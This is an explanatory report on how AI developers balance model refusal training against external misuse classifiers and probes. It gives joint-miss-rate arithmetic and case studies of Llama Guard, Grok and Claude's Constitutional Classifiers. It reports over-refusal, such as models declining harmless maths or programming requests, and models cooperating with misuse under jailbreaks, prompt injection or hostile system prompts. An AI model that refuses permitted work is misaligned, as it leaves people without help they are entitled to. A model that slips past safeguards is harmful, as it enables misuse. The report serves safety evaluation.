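# Fewer model refusals, more external classifiers: how AI developers redistribute misuse protection

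## How refusals and classifiers divide the work of preventing misuse

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can help with harmful tasks, such as writing malware, as well as useful ones. Their developers publish policies that forbid harmful uses and enforce them mainly in two ways. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests that the policy forbids. Misuse classifiers are separate automated systems that check the prompt, the reply or the model's internal activations and block what looks dangerous. Developers also ban accounts and restrict access. Together, these protections make up the safety stack. The model layer is the protection that comes from the model's own trained behaviour, measured with every external safeguard off. The classifier layer is the protection that classifiers add while the model is in use.

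Developers used to rely mainly on refusals to prevent misuse. Clifford's overview *Preventing AI Misuse*, written when GPT-4 was new, described further training of the model as the primary way companies reduced harmful outputs, and noted that it also made models refuse some harmless requests. Since 2024, several developers have trained their models to refuse less and have added classifiers in a few high-risk fields, chiefly biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Whether the public is still as well protected depends on how often refusals and classifiers each fail, and on whether they fail on the same requests.

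### How refusal training works, and why it overshoots

After its initial training on text, a model has no particular tendency to refuse requests, so developers add one through further training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers write example requests with the replies they want, including refusals, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In a variant of this method, an AI system compares the replies using written principles. Most developers combine these methods.

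Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective in a simple form:

loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the model's replies are from the target replies. The weight α ranges from 0 to 1, and at α = 1 the model trains only on refusals.

The trouble comes from the harmless parts of the harmful training examples. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers, is objectionable only because of the deception. But it also contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and training links those phrases to refusal too. Xue and colleagues call such harmless phrases refusal triggers. To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of harmful training requests and keep the rest.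 A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally and securely.

An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before refusal training and all of them after training on refusals alone. With four fifths of the weight on harmless examples (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%. Refusals fell to 45% when the researchers paraphrased the requests progressively further from the originals, which is consistent with the wording causing the refusals.

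Over-refusal means declining, or needlessly hedging, a request that the policy allows. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the programmer's question "How to kill a python process" as an example. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), researchers usually measure over-refusal with XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless prompts that contain risky-looking language. Developers also train models against each new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this training can leave a model so cautious that it declines ordinary medical questions.

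### What classifiers read, and what they leave alone

The same computation that produces a model's answers also produces its refusals. The model can use the whole conversation to decide how to respond, and it can answer in part, such as by explaining a principle but leaving out the instructions. A classifier instead produces a score, and the system intervenes if the score passes a threshold.

An input classifier reads the prompt but has no information about the model's reply. An output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. A basic output classifier does not see the prompt, though, and some replies look harmless without it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers that Anthropic had used around Claude with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together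 with its prompt.

An activation classifier, usually called a probe, is a small formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally while processing the conversation, rather than to the text. The formula is often just a weighted sum. A probe's main advantage is that it takes little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that a probe reuses the model's internal numbers, while a text classifier needs another language model to process the output.

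Developers can chain classifiers. One of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested runs a low-compute classifier on all traffic and passes roughly 10% to a classifier that uses more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm there only triggers a closer check. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a probe chained to a language-model classifier did better than either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two, which suggests that they detect partly different things.

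Classifiers are also easier to change. A developer can adjust a classifier's threshold without training anything, and can change a prompted classifier (a language model instructed to judge text) by rewriting its instructions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, probes are relatively quick to retrain, though each new version of the main model generally needs a new probe, while custom-trained classifiers take longer to develop. A developer who wants to change what the main model itself refuses has to train it again and then check that its other behavior hasn't changed. The filing-cabinet experiment shows why that check matters.

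Refusal training can cover all of a developer's usage policy, from nerve agents to harassment, but classifiers usually cover less. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each designed to detect one kind of harm. They can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A well-guarded product can therefore have two strong layers of protection against a question about pathogens but only one against a request for help with fraud.

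### Two ways to refuse less

Suppose a system gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100 and refuses anything above a threshold. Classifiers work this way. A model has no single visible threshold for refusals, but the comparison holds well enough. The scores below are invented.

| Request | Kind | Score | Threshold 50 | Threshold 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a nerve agent at home | harmful | 95 | refuses | refuses |
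| Write ransomware for a hospital network | harmful | 85 | refuses | refuses |
| Pose as a colleague's bank to get her password | harmful | 60 | refuses | **answers** |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | harmless | 65 | **refuses** | answers |
| How do I kill a Python process? | harmless | 55 | **refuses** | answers |
| Give me a recipe for lentil soup | harmless | 5 | answers | answers |

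Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 removes both over-refusals but also lets the phishing email through. The miss rate, the share of harmful requests that a layer lets through, rises from zero to one in three. Changing the threshold doesn't make the scores any more or less accurate.

Now leave the threshold at 50 and improve the scores instead:

| Request | Kind | Old score | New score | Result at threshold 50 |
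|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a nerve agent at home | harmful | 95 | 97 | refuses |
| Write ransomware for a hospital network | harmful | 85 | 92 | refuses |
| Pose as a colleague's bank to get her password | harmful | 60 | 80 | refuses |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | harmless | 65 | 25 | answers |
| How do I kill a Python process? | harmless | 55 | 5 | answers |
| Give me a recipe for lentil soup | harmless | 5 | 2 | answers |

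The same two over-refusals disappear and no harmful request gets through. This is better discrimination, because the system separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately. A developer who announces "fewer refusals" may have improved discrimination or may have moved the threshold. Determining which requires not just the over-refusal rate but also the miss rate on harmful requests before and after the change.

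Real changes tend to be mixtures. Xue and colleagues went on to train their Llama model on harmless examples built from the refusal triggers, in place of a general-purpose set of instructions. With the general-purpose set, the refusal-trained model had turned down 96% of the maths word problems in a standard test, which is absurd. With the matched examples it turned down 1%. Refusals on OR-Bench prompts fell from nearly 100% to 59%, still far above the 17% from before any refusal training. Meanwhile the rate at which the model went along with harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8% on one benchmark. So most of the improvement came from discrimination, with some loosening alongside it. (The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so a polite evasion could escape the count.)

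Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, got a smaller improvement without retraining the model or reducing its refusals of malicious requests. They adjusted how the model picks its next word. Refusals of harmless requests that resemble malicious ones fell by 10.35% on average over five datasets, while refusals of malicious requests rose by 0.13%.

Classifiers can improve in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues set their old and new systems to each refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, then had human testers attack both. The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, an exchange classifier, which is about half the rate. Two is a small count, and the systems protected different Claude models, but fixing the refusal rate first is the right way to compare them. Their final system,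 which adds probes, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while Anthropic's earlier classifiers had refused 0.38%.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Write m for the miss rate of the model layer and c for the miss rate of the classifier layer. A harmful request does damage only if both layers let it through. The share that does so is the joint miss rate:

joint miss rate = m × (chance that the classifier misses a request the model has missed)

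If the model misses a share m of harmful requests, the classifier misses a share c, and the two fail independently, then the joint miss rate is mc. The rate is higher if they tend to fail on the same requests, but it can't exceed the smaller of m and c, because every request that both miss counts toward each layer's own miss rate. It can also be lower than mc, and it is zero if the classifier catches everything the model misses.

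In an invented example, the classifier misses 2% of harmful requests, and a developer loosens the model so that m rises from 5% to 20%. The table shows what happens to every 100 harmful requests.

| | Independent, m = 5% | Independent, m = 20% | Full overlap, m = 5% | Full overlap, m = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers stop it | 93.1 | 78.4 | 95 | 80 |
| Only the classifier stops it | 4.9 | 19.6 | 3 | 18 |
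| Only the model stops it | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither stops it (joint miss) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gets through if the classifier fails | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

If the model and the classifier fail independently, the share of harmful requests blocked when the model refuses less falls from 99.9% to 99.6%. That is four times as many harmful answers, though the change would be hard to see on a chart of block rates. If someone finds a way past the classifier, 20 in 100 harmful requests get through, compared with 5 when the model refused more.

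With full overlap, the score stays at 98% because the model layer was already missing every request that the classifier missed. The exposure behind the classifier still quadruples.

The rows that begin with "only" show each layer's safety load, which is the share of harmful requests that only that layer stops. The important change here is the rise in the classifier's load from 4.9% to 19.6% in the independent case, which the overall score barely reflects.

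Most real pairs will lie between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two safeguards that judge the same input:

joint miss rate = mc + ρ√(m(1 − m)c(1 − c))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, and ρ = 0 means the misses are independent. In the example, a modest ρ of 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 0.7% to 1.5%. Correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, but the second layer still helps whenever it blocks something the first lets through.

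### Whether the layers fail on the same requests

The chance that all safeguards fail together depends heavily on ρ. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. The programmers had similar training and made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

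Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect in checks that approve or block the actions of AI agents. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, they would both have missed 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2%. One of those judges and a layer of fixed text-matching rules together missed 1.3%, close to the rate expected from independent errors, even though the rules alone were worse than the judge. Adding more rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the judges had missed. The test had no attacker adapting to the checks, and results for agent actions may not carry over to chat requests. Still, Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, and a model paired with a classifier fine-tuned from one of its relatives looks more like two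 judges than like a judge and a set of rules.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) provides more direct evidence. On harmful requests in their mildest wording, an activation monitor called Latent Guard flagged 66% of the requests the model refused but only 24% of those it answered. The formula for the joint miss rate uses the share of answered requests that the monitor misses, so the multiplier is 76%. A developer who estimates c on blunt requests, most of which the model would refuse anyway, will get an overly favorable estimate. In 15 of the study's 21 pairs of detectors, both detectors missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent.

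Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, offer a reason why probes in particular behave like this. They compared monitors with the models' own refusals in 15 open models, at equal false-alarm rates. Monitors that read the activations just before the reply begins caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%. But these monitors largely track the model's decision to refuse. Monitors that read the activations at the end of the user's request are much more independent of that decision, but they catch fewer harmful prompts than refusals do.

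If production probes work the same way, training a model to refuse less could also weaken the probe, at least until the developer retrains it. This is an inference from research probes on fairly small models and has not been established for Claude or Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes and text classifiers complement each other, but that finding doesn't show how either one overlaps with the model's refusals.

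The value of c for a given classifier also varies with the attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the same guard model held attack success to 3% against one automated attacker and 19% against another. The 2% in the worked example would therefore need a label identifying the attacks it refers to.

### Which figures would show a weakened layer

A combined score can stay almost flat while one layer weakens. To reveal the change, developers would need to publish the model's miss rate with the classifiers off, the classifier's miss rate on the same requests, and the joint miss rate. Because the four outcomes in the arithmetic table always add up to 100, these three numbers are enough to calculate all four outcomes and the safety load of each layer. The joint miss rate alone doesn't show how much each layer contributes. A stack that stops 99.6% of harmful requests might contain a model that misses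 20% and a good classifier, or a model that misses 0.4% and a classifier that contributes nothing.

Reports should include the over-refusal rate alongside these figures, because a system can achieve a low miss rate by refusing nearly everything. All of the figures also have to come from the same kind of requests before and after a change, or a harder test will make the model look weaker. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards both singly and in combination, so companies probably have many of these numbers already. How much they publish varies widely. This matters in practice because the model layer of OpenAI's safeguards got worse in one 2026 release before the company rebuilt it in a later one.

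Where no classifier runs, the joint miss rate is just m, because the model's refusals are the only protection. In the example, the joint rate would then rise from 5% to 20%. This applies to any harmful request outside the fields that a developer's classifiers cover. It also applies to many models that people download and run themselves, because whoever runs the model decides whether to keep the filter. Clifford noted that users can often disable such filters by changing a few lines of code. Refusals are not secure in these models either. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several Llama models for under $200.

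## Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok: when the added filter is optional or narrow

Meta and xAI both add a filter to their models, but still leave many harmful requests to the model's own refusals. Meta lets anyone download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its Llama models. It offers a separate misuse classifier, Llama Guard, but whoever runs a copy of Llama can leave it out. xAI runs its Grok models itself and so controls the filter, but built it for a short list of topics.

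### Llama Guard and the price of a filter

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that later Llama models refuse substantially fewer harmless requests than earlier ones. It measured how often models turn down ordinary language tasks, such as rating how polite or offensive a text is, when the prompt assigns them a social identity. Newer models don't always refuse less, though. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused 7.71% of the politeness tasks and 13.18% of the offensiveness tasks, far more than the first Gemma models.

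Those tests contain only harmless requests, so they can't show whether Meta improved Llama's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just moved its threshold for refusing. For Llama 3, Meta also tested harmful requests. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company collected human-written adversarial and borderline prompts for each category of risk. It used the adversarial prompts to measure the violation rate, which corresponds to the miss rate, and the borderline prompts to measure over-refusal, which it calls the false refusal rate.

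Both rates come from Meta's internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't rerun. The false refusal rate also overstates how often an ordinary user would be wrongly refused, since few people ask mainly borderline questions.

Measuring the two rates together is also the way to weigh a filter's benefits against its drawbacks. Llama Guard can block an answer but can't make the model give one, so adding it can't raise the violation rate or lower the false refusal rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 10% of adversarial prompts and wrongly refuses 5% of borderline ones. The filter catches 80% of the harmful requests that the model answers and wrongly blocks 4% of the harmless requests it answers. Violations fall from 10% to 2%, and false refusals rise from 5% to 8.8%. The operator has to deal with users annoyed by the extra refusals, while most of the benefit of fewer violations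 goes to other people.

How much an added filter increases refusals probably differs a lot by topic. Llama Guard 3 sorts harm into 14 categories, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used the same 14 to record what models from several developers decline themselves, excluding any blocks by the surrounding service. The models declined about 95% of requests about violent crimes, 92% of those about sex-related crimes, 91% of those about suicide and self-harm, and 47% of those for specialized advice. On violent crime, a filter that enforced every category would mostly block requests the models already decline. It would add far more blocks on specialized advice, where a block is also most likely to be an over-refusal.

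The same study recorded no service-level refusals for either the 8-billion- or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so all of the refusals came from the models' training.

### What open weights do to the arithmetic

When a filter is optional, a combined score describes only the copies that run it. Let s be the share of harmful requests that go to a copy with the filter switched on. Then:

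overall miss rate = s × (joint miss rate) + (1 − s) × m

In the earlier invented example, where the classifier misses 2% of harmful requests and the model's own miss rate m rises from 5% to 20%, independent failures give these rates:

| Share of harmful requests that meet the filter | Overall miss rate, m = 5% | Overall miss rate, m = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Half | 2.55% | 10.2% |
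| None | 5% | 20% |

Loosening the model reduces protection by 0.3 percentage points when the filter covers every request, but by more than 7 when it covers half of them. Half is probably too high an estimate, because people choose which copy of the model to use. Someone who wants help with a crime can look for a service without Llama Guard or run Llama at home, which makes s zero for that person, whatever its value for everyone else.

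Because Llama Guard is optional, it can't justify reducing Llama's refusals. A reduction needs no justification if Llama has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since it answers no additional harmful requests. But if Meta has simply raised the threshold for refusing, nothing blocks the additional harmful answers in copies that run without the filter. Llama's own refusals are also only a starting point, given how cheaply the researchers Clifford cites undid its safety training.

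### Muse, which Meta assessed inside its own product

Meta's 2026 model Muse Spark runs inside Meta AI, the company's own assistant, where Meta can keep every safeguard on. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities would likely reach its "high risk" category before safeguards. It then added several layers of mitigation and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* says that tests of a related version without safeguards could not rule out high chemical and biological risk, and that the same mitigations reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

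Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires safeguards before Meta deploys a model that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The safeguards are therefore part of the case for release, which an optional filter could not be. The case also depends on how the model is released. Meta assessed Muse Spark Contemplating as a chat interface within Meta AI, and the result would not carry over to a downloadable version.

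Meta tested Muse Spark before and after applying its protections, which is the right design for detecting a weak layer. But the change in its risk category from "high" to "moderate or lower" reflects all the protections combined. Meta attributes Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training and system-level guardrails together, so one of these could weaken without changing the risk category.

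The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. It does not cover fraud or harassment, so the promise to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready does not apply to them.

### Grok 4: the model judges intent, the filter judges topic

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a different problem from over-refusal. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that earlier Grok models had been willing to facilitate serious criminal activity. It was therefore building up both layers, and had little refusal to trade away. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), a February draft of its risk management framework, had listed refusal training and classifiers on inputs and outputs among the safeguards it might use. Grok 4 then came out in July 2025 with no safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote at the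 time. The card followed on 20 August.

xAI trains and instructs Grok 4 to decline requests that show clear intent to do severe, imminent harm to others. Its examples include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud and hacking. xAI explains the narrow wording by the model's position: a model sees little context and often can't tell malice from curiosity. A question with no stated purpose should therefore usually get an answer.

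The filters are separate models that test for topic rather than intent, rejecting requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. For weapons, they screen for detailed help with the critical steps that xAI (2025) lists in its risk management framework. This division is sensible because the topic filter is meant to stop someone who passes the intent test by asking about a pathogen in the tone of a curious student. But a hacker who adopts the same tone faces no second test, because no filter covers hacking.

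xAI gave reasons for stopping there. On cybersecurity it considered the refusal policy sufficient because models were still much weaker than human professionals at hacking from start to finish. On nuclear and radiological weapons it pointed to government controls over information and materials. The first reason expires as models improve. By April 2026, when the company published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model's success rate on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 43% to 53%. xAI now argued that Grok did not exceed the frontier of capability, and so did not substantially increase the risk. That is a weaker argument. It compares Grok with its rivals, and the rivals might be dangerous too.

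In xAI's published tests, Grok 4 answered 0% of several thousand harmful requests, and at most 1% when xAI added jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out malicious tasks with software tools, it complied with 14%. xAI credits much of this performance to the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message, and says that putting the refusal policy there "greatly reduces" harmful answers. The model card has no score for the model without that prompt, none for the filters, and no comparison of answer rates with the filter on and off.

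xAI evidently thought the prompt mattered. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published a month later, describes a fixed prefix that xAI attached to every use of the model through its API, the interface outside developers build on. The prefix restated the safety policy.

### Grok 4.1: separate scores for model and filter

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) scores the model and the filter separately, which comes close to providing the figures that would reveal a weakened layer. The model answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 5% with it off, though these scores still include the effect of the system prompt. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology and none of those for restricted chemistry. When the tester added a prompt injection, text meant to subvert the system's instructions, the filter missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry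 requests.

xAI found that an error had limited its earlier tests to English prompts, while the new tests covered six languages. The rise from 0% to 7% since Grok 4 therefore doesn't prove that refusals got worse.

Readers can use the separate scores for the model and the filter to estimate how many biology requests get past both. If the model misses 7% and the filter misses 3%, about 0.2% get through when their misses are independent, and 3% when the misses overlap completely. Fraud requests have no filter, so 7% still get through. These estimates are rough because xAI measured the 7% on requests across its whole policy and the 3% on a separate set of biology requests. No Grok card with such scores reports a test of the model and the filter on the same requests.

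An outside evaluation, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable" and found that Grok directed users to help only on the most explicit mentions of self-harm. Self-harm is one of the filtered topics, but blocking a request is different from directing someone to help, so this result counts against the whole system more than against the filter.

### Grok 4.20: a clean refusal score beside a worse one

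For Grok 4.20, xAI moved more of the refusal policy into training. It trained the model on examples of reasoning through the policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests to help it better distinguish the two. The answer rate on the standard refusal test returned to 0%, this time on the multilingual set.

xAI also published an audit in which an automated tool puts the model into longer scenarios and pressures it to cooperate with misuse. The audit went back over two older models as well, and it changes the picture of all three.

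| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 0% (English only) | 7% | 0% |
| AgentHarm tasks carried out | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Audit: cooperated with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Audit: cooperated as an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Audit: as an agent, with a system prompt that encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Filter's own miss rate, biology | not given | 3% | not given |

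(The Grok 4.1 figures in the first two rows are for its reasoning mode.)

Grok 4.1 helped with misuse more often than Grok 4 did, and much more often in chat. When xAI released Grok 4.1, it wrote that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, which was a fair description of the single-message test results. The drop in refusals became public five months later, after the next model had already reversed it.

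The last audit row shows a weakness of relying on instructions. xAI says the figure rose to 32% because the model is better at obeying system prompts. That kind of obedience was a safeguard for Grok 4 because xAI wrote the prompt, but it works against the refusal policy when somebody else writes it. xAI's simpler test, which puts stock jailbreaks into the system prompt, missed the problem and gave a violation rate of 0%.

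The AgentHarm score also got worse, rising from 14% to 30%. The benchmark's tasks include fraud, cybercrime and harassment, all outside the chemistry and biology filter, so protection there depends almost entirely on the model's refusals. xAI described the result in the same words it had used for Grok 4.1, saying that the model "refuses most requests". In describing the filter, it kept the phrase about refusing "almost all direct requests" but dropped the numbers.

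### Grok 4.6: more topics, fewer certainties about where the filter runs

By August 2026, xAI was trading as SpaceXAI. It released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) calls the model's safeguards the company's best-calibrated to date. Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 10 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The detailed figures are in the card for the older Grok 4.6.

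SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) adds "cyber-specific safeguards" to the filters on weapons, self-harm and child abuse material, but says these filters run "on some deployment surfaces". For Grok 4, the company had claimed biological weapons filters across all product surfaces. Customers can reach Grok 4.6 through the API, two coding tools, office add-ins and several outside gateways, but SpaceXAI doesn't specify which of these have the filters. The change may only reflect more careful wording. Taken literally, it means some people use Grok without these filters, much like people who run Llama without Llama Guard.

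Most of the refusal scores improved or held steady. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93% of general harmful requests, compared with 1.10% for Grok 4.5, and refused every dangerous request in the company's own biology and chemistry suites. Compliance fell from 0.73% to 0.04% under standard jailbreaks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public test. On an internal hacking benchmark, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful and dual-use requests and refused none of the harmless ones. SpaceXAI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7% of the harmful and dual-use requests on the same benchmark, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with 22.8%. Those companies may allow some dual-use requests on purpose, so the gap may reflect differences in policy as well as in the strength of safeguards.

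The hacking score, like the general description of refusals, covers the whole stack. The closest measure of the model layer is a biology test from a part of the card where SpaceXAI normally switches off its production safeguards. In that test, Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most severe dual-use requests, up from 83.3%. SpaceXAI describes these requests as non-malicious, so working biologists might object to some of the refusals.

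SpaceXAI treats refusing routine biology as a failure just as serious as assisting misuse, and cites results from an outside firm, LatchBio, to support the balance it has struck. On LatchBio's test, Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of disguised or hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of routine ones, and no other system passed 50% on both. Grok 4.6 distinguished the two kinds of task well, but it did not refuse about two in five of the disguised or hazardous ones, despite scoring 100% on SpaceXAI's own biology suite. Disguise probably accounts for much of the difference.

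LatchBio also found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself and very few from system-level or API-level blocks, while the other models in the test relied overwhelmingly on outside moderation. An input filter acts before the model replies, so if Grok's filter was running, it let through nearly every request that the model then refused. Either the filter was off on the interface LatchBio used, or it did not recognize the disguised tasks. In both cases, protection came almost entirely from the model, and removing the filter would have changed little.

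So the Grok model itself still provides fairly strong protection against biological misuse when the filter is absent. The evidence on fraud and harassment is thinner. The last AgentHarm figure was 30%, for Grok 4.20, and SpaceXAI left that test out of the Grok 4.6 card.

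## Anthropic in 2024 and 2025: fewer refusals in Claude and classifiers against weapons misuse

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so, unlike Meta, it can decide which filters surround them. In 2024 and 2025 it trained successive models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and it also built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It said that needless refusals made Claude less useful, and that it added the classifiers because models were getting better at weapons-related science and attackers could already get past refusal training.

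### Over-refusal scores from Claude 3 onwards

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 in three sizes, from smallest to largest Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. AIwire's (2024) launch report included a section headed "Fewer Refusals" and noted that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* acknowledges that fixing this is risky because a model trained to be more helpful may also lean towards harmful behavior. It reports that Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of the prompts in XSTest, the collection of harmless prompts with risky-looking wording, while Claude 3 Opus refused 9%.

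Only Opus improved on XSTest. Three months later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gave scores for all three Claude 3 models and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also used WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, split into toxic and non-toxic prompts.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic WildChat prompts refused | 90.0% | 93.6% | 92.0% | 96.4% |
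| Non-toxic WildChat prompts wrongly refused | 6.6% | 8.8% | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| XSTest prompts wrongly refused | 33.1% | 36.6% | 8.3% | 1.7% |

On XSTest, Haiku and Sonnet refused needlessly about as often as Claude 2.1, while Opus did better. On ordinary WildChat conversations the order reversed, and Opus refused the most. A developer could truthfully advertise either Haiku or Opus as the model with fewer needless refusals, depending on the test.

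The change from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is easier to interpret because all three scores improved. The newer model answered 3.6% of the toxic prompts, down from 8%, and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones on both tests. It was therefore better at telling toxic prompts from harmless ones, at least on these prompts. Anthropic still counted refusals as a real protection against weapons misuse then. It wrote in the addendum that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused dangerous queries often enough to make it much less useful for clearly harmful purposes, but it gave no figure.

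Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, it made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than the latest Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its standard mode, and 31% fewer when it reasoned at length before answering. Anthropic generated prompts of varying harmfulness on many topics, collected several Claude replies to each, and used classifiers to score every reply for refusal, policy violation and helpfulness. It then paired the replies and taught the model to prefer the less violating one if either broke the policy, and the more helpful one otherwise.

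This ordering is sensible because it compares helpfulness only among acceptable replies, which should keep training from rewarding the model for answering something it ought to refuse. How well this works depends on the classifier that detects violations, since a violation it misses will look like a helpful answer.

Anthropic also changed how it measured refusals. In the older tests, each prompt was labeled harmful or harmless in advance, and Claude was supposed to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. As Claude learned to give safe, partial answers to worrying questions, some good replies began to count as errors. In the new scheme, a second model writes several replies that are as helpful as possible. If Claude refuses and at least one of these replies is both helpful and within the policy, the refusal counts as unnecessary. For example, it is unnecessary to refuse to name the Minecraft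 buildings whose destruction would cause the most casualties, but appropriate to refuse to give a recipe for the nerve agent sarin.

The new method assesses the model more fairly but makes changes over time harder to track. The 45% figure is a relative reduction on Anthropic's own prompts, so it cannot be added to the table above. Anthropic says it continued to see low rates of policy violation on harmful requests. The method also measures Claude against the current response policy, so a more permissive policy would reclassify some violations as helpful answers even if the model stayed the same.

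In the same system card, Anthropic reported fewer refusals and said it was speeding up work on targeted classifiers, because some participants in its trials had done better on weapons-related tasks with the model's help. It thought its next model might well need stronger safeguards. It didn't cite the classifiers as the reason for refusing less.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the research that led to the classifiers. The "constitution" in the name is a list of written rules for the classifier, separate from the constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude's behavior.

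The rules list both harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the harmless list includes common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Without the harmless list, a classifier trained only on forbidden content could learn to block chemistry in general.

Next, a language model turns the rules into training data by writing requests in every category on both lists and then replying to them. It has to be a helpful-only model, which Anthropic has trained to be useful but not to refuse, because an ordinary Claude would refuse to write the harmful examples. Another model removes any remaining refusals. Software then translates and rewords the examples and applies known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize the same content in many forms. An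 automated attacker adds new jailbreaks, and Anthropic mixes in harmless text collected from contractors.

The researchers then fine-tune two language models on this material, one as an input classifier and one as an output classifier. The output classifier updates its score at every token (a word or piece of a word), and its training loss has two parts:

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all tokens of (error in predicting whether the whole reply is harmful)

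The first part, weighted by λ, maintains the classifier's ability to understand text. The second part trains it to predict, from the opening of a reply, how the rest will turn out. During training, the researchers gradually switch from judging each token's score separately to judging the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier is used, since a single score above the threshold ends the reply.

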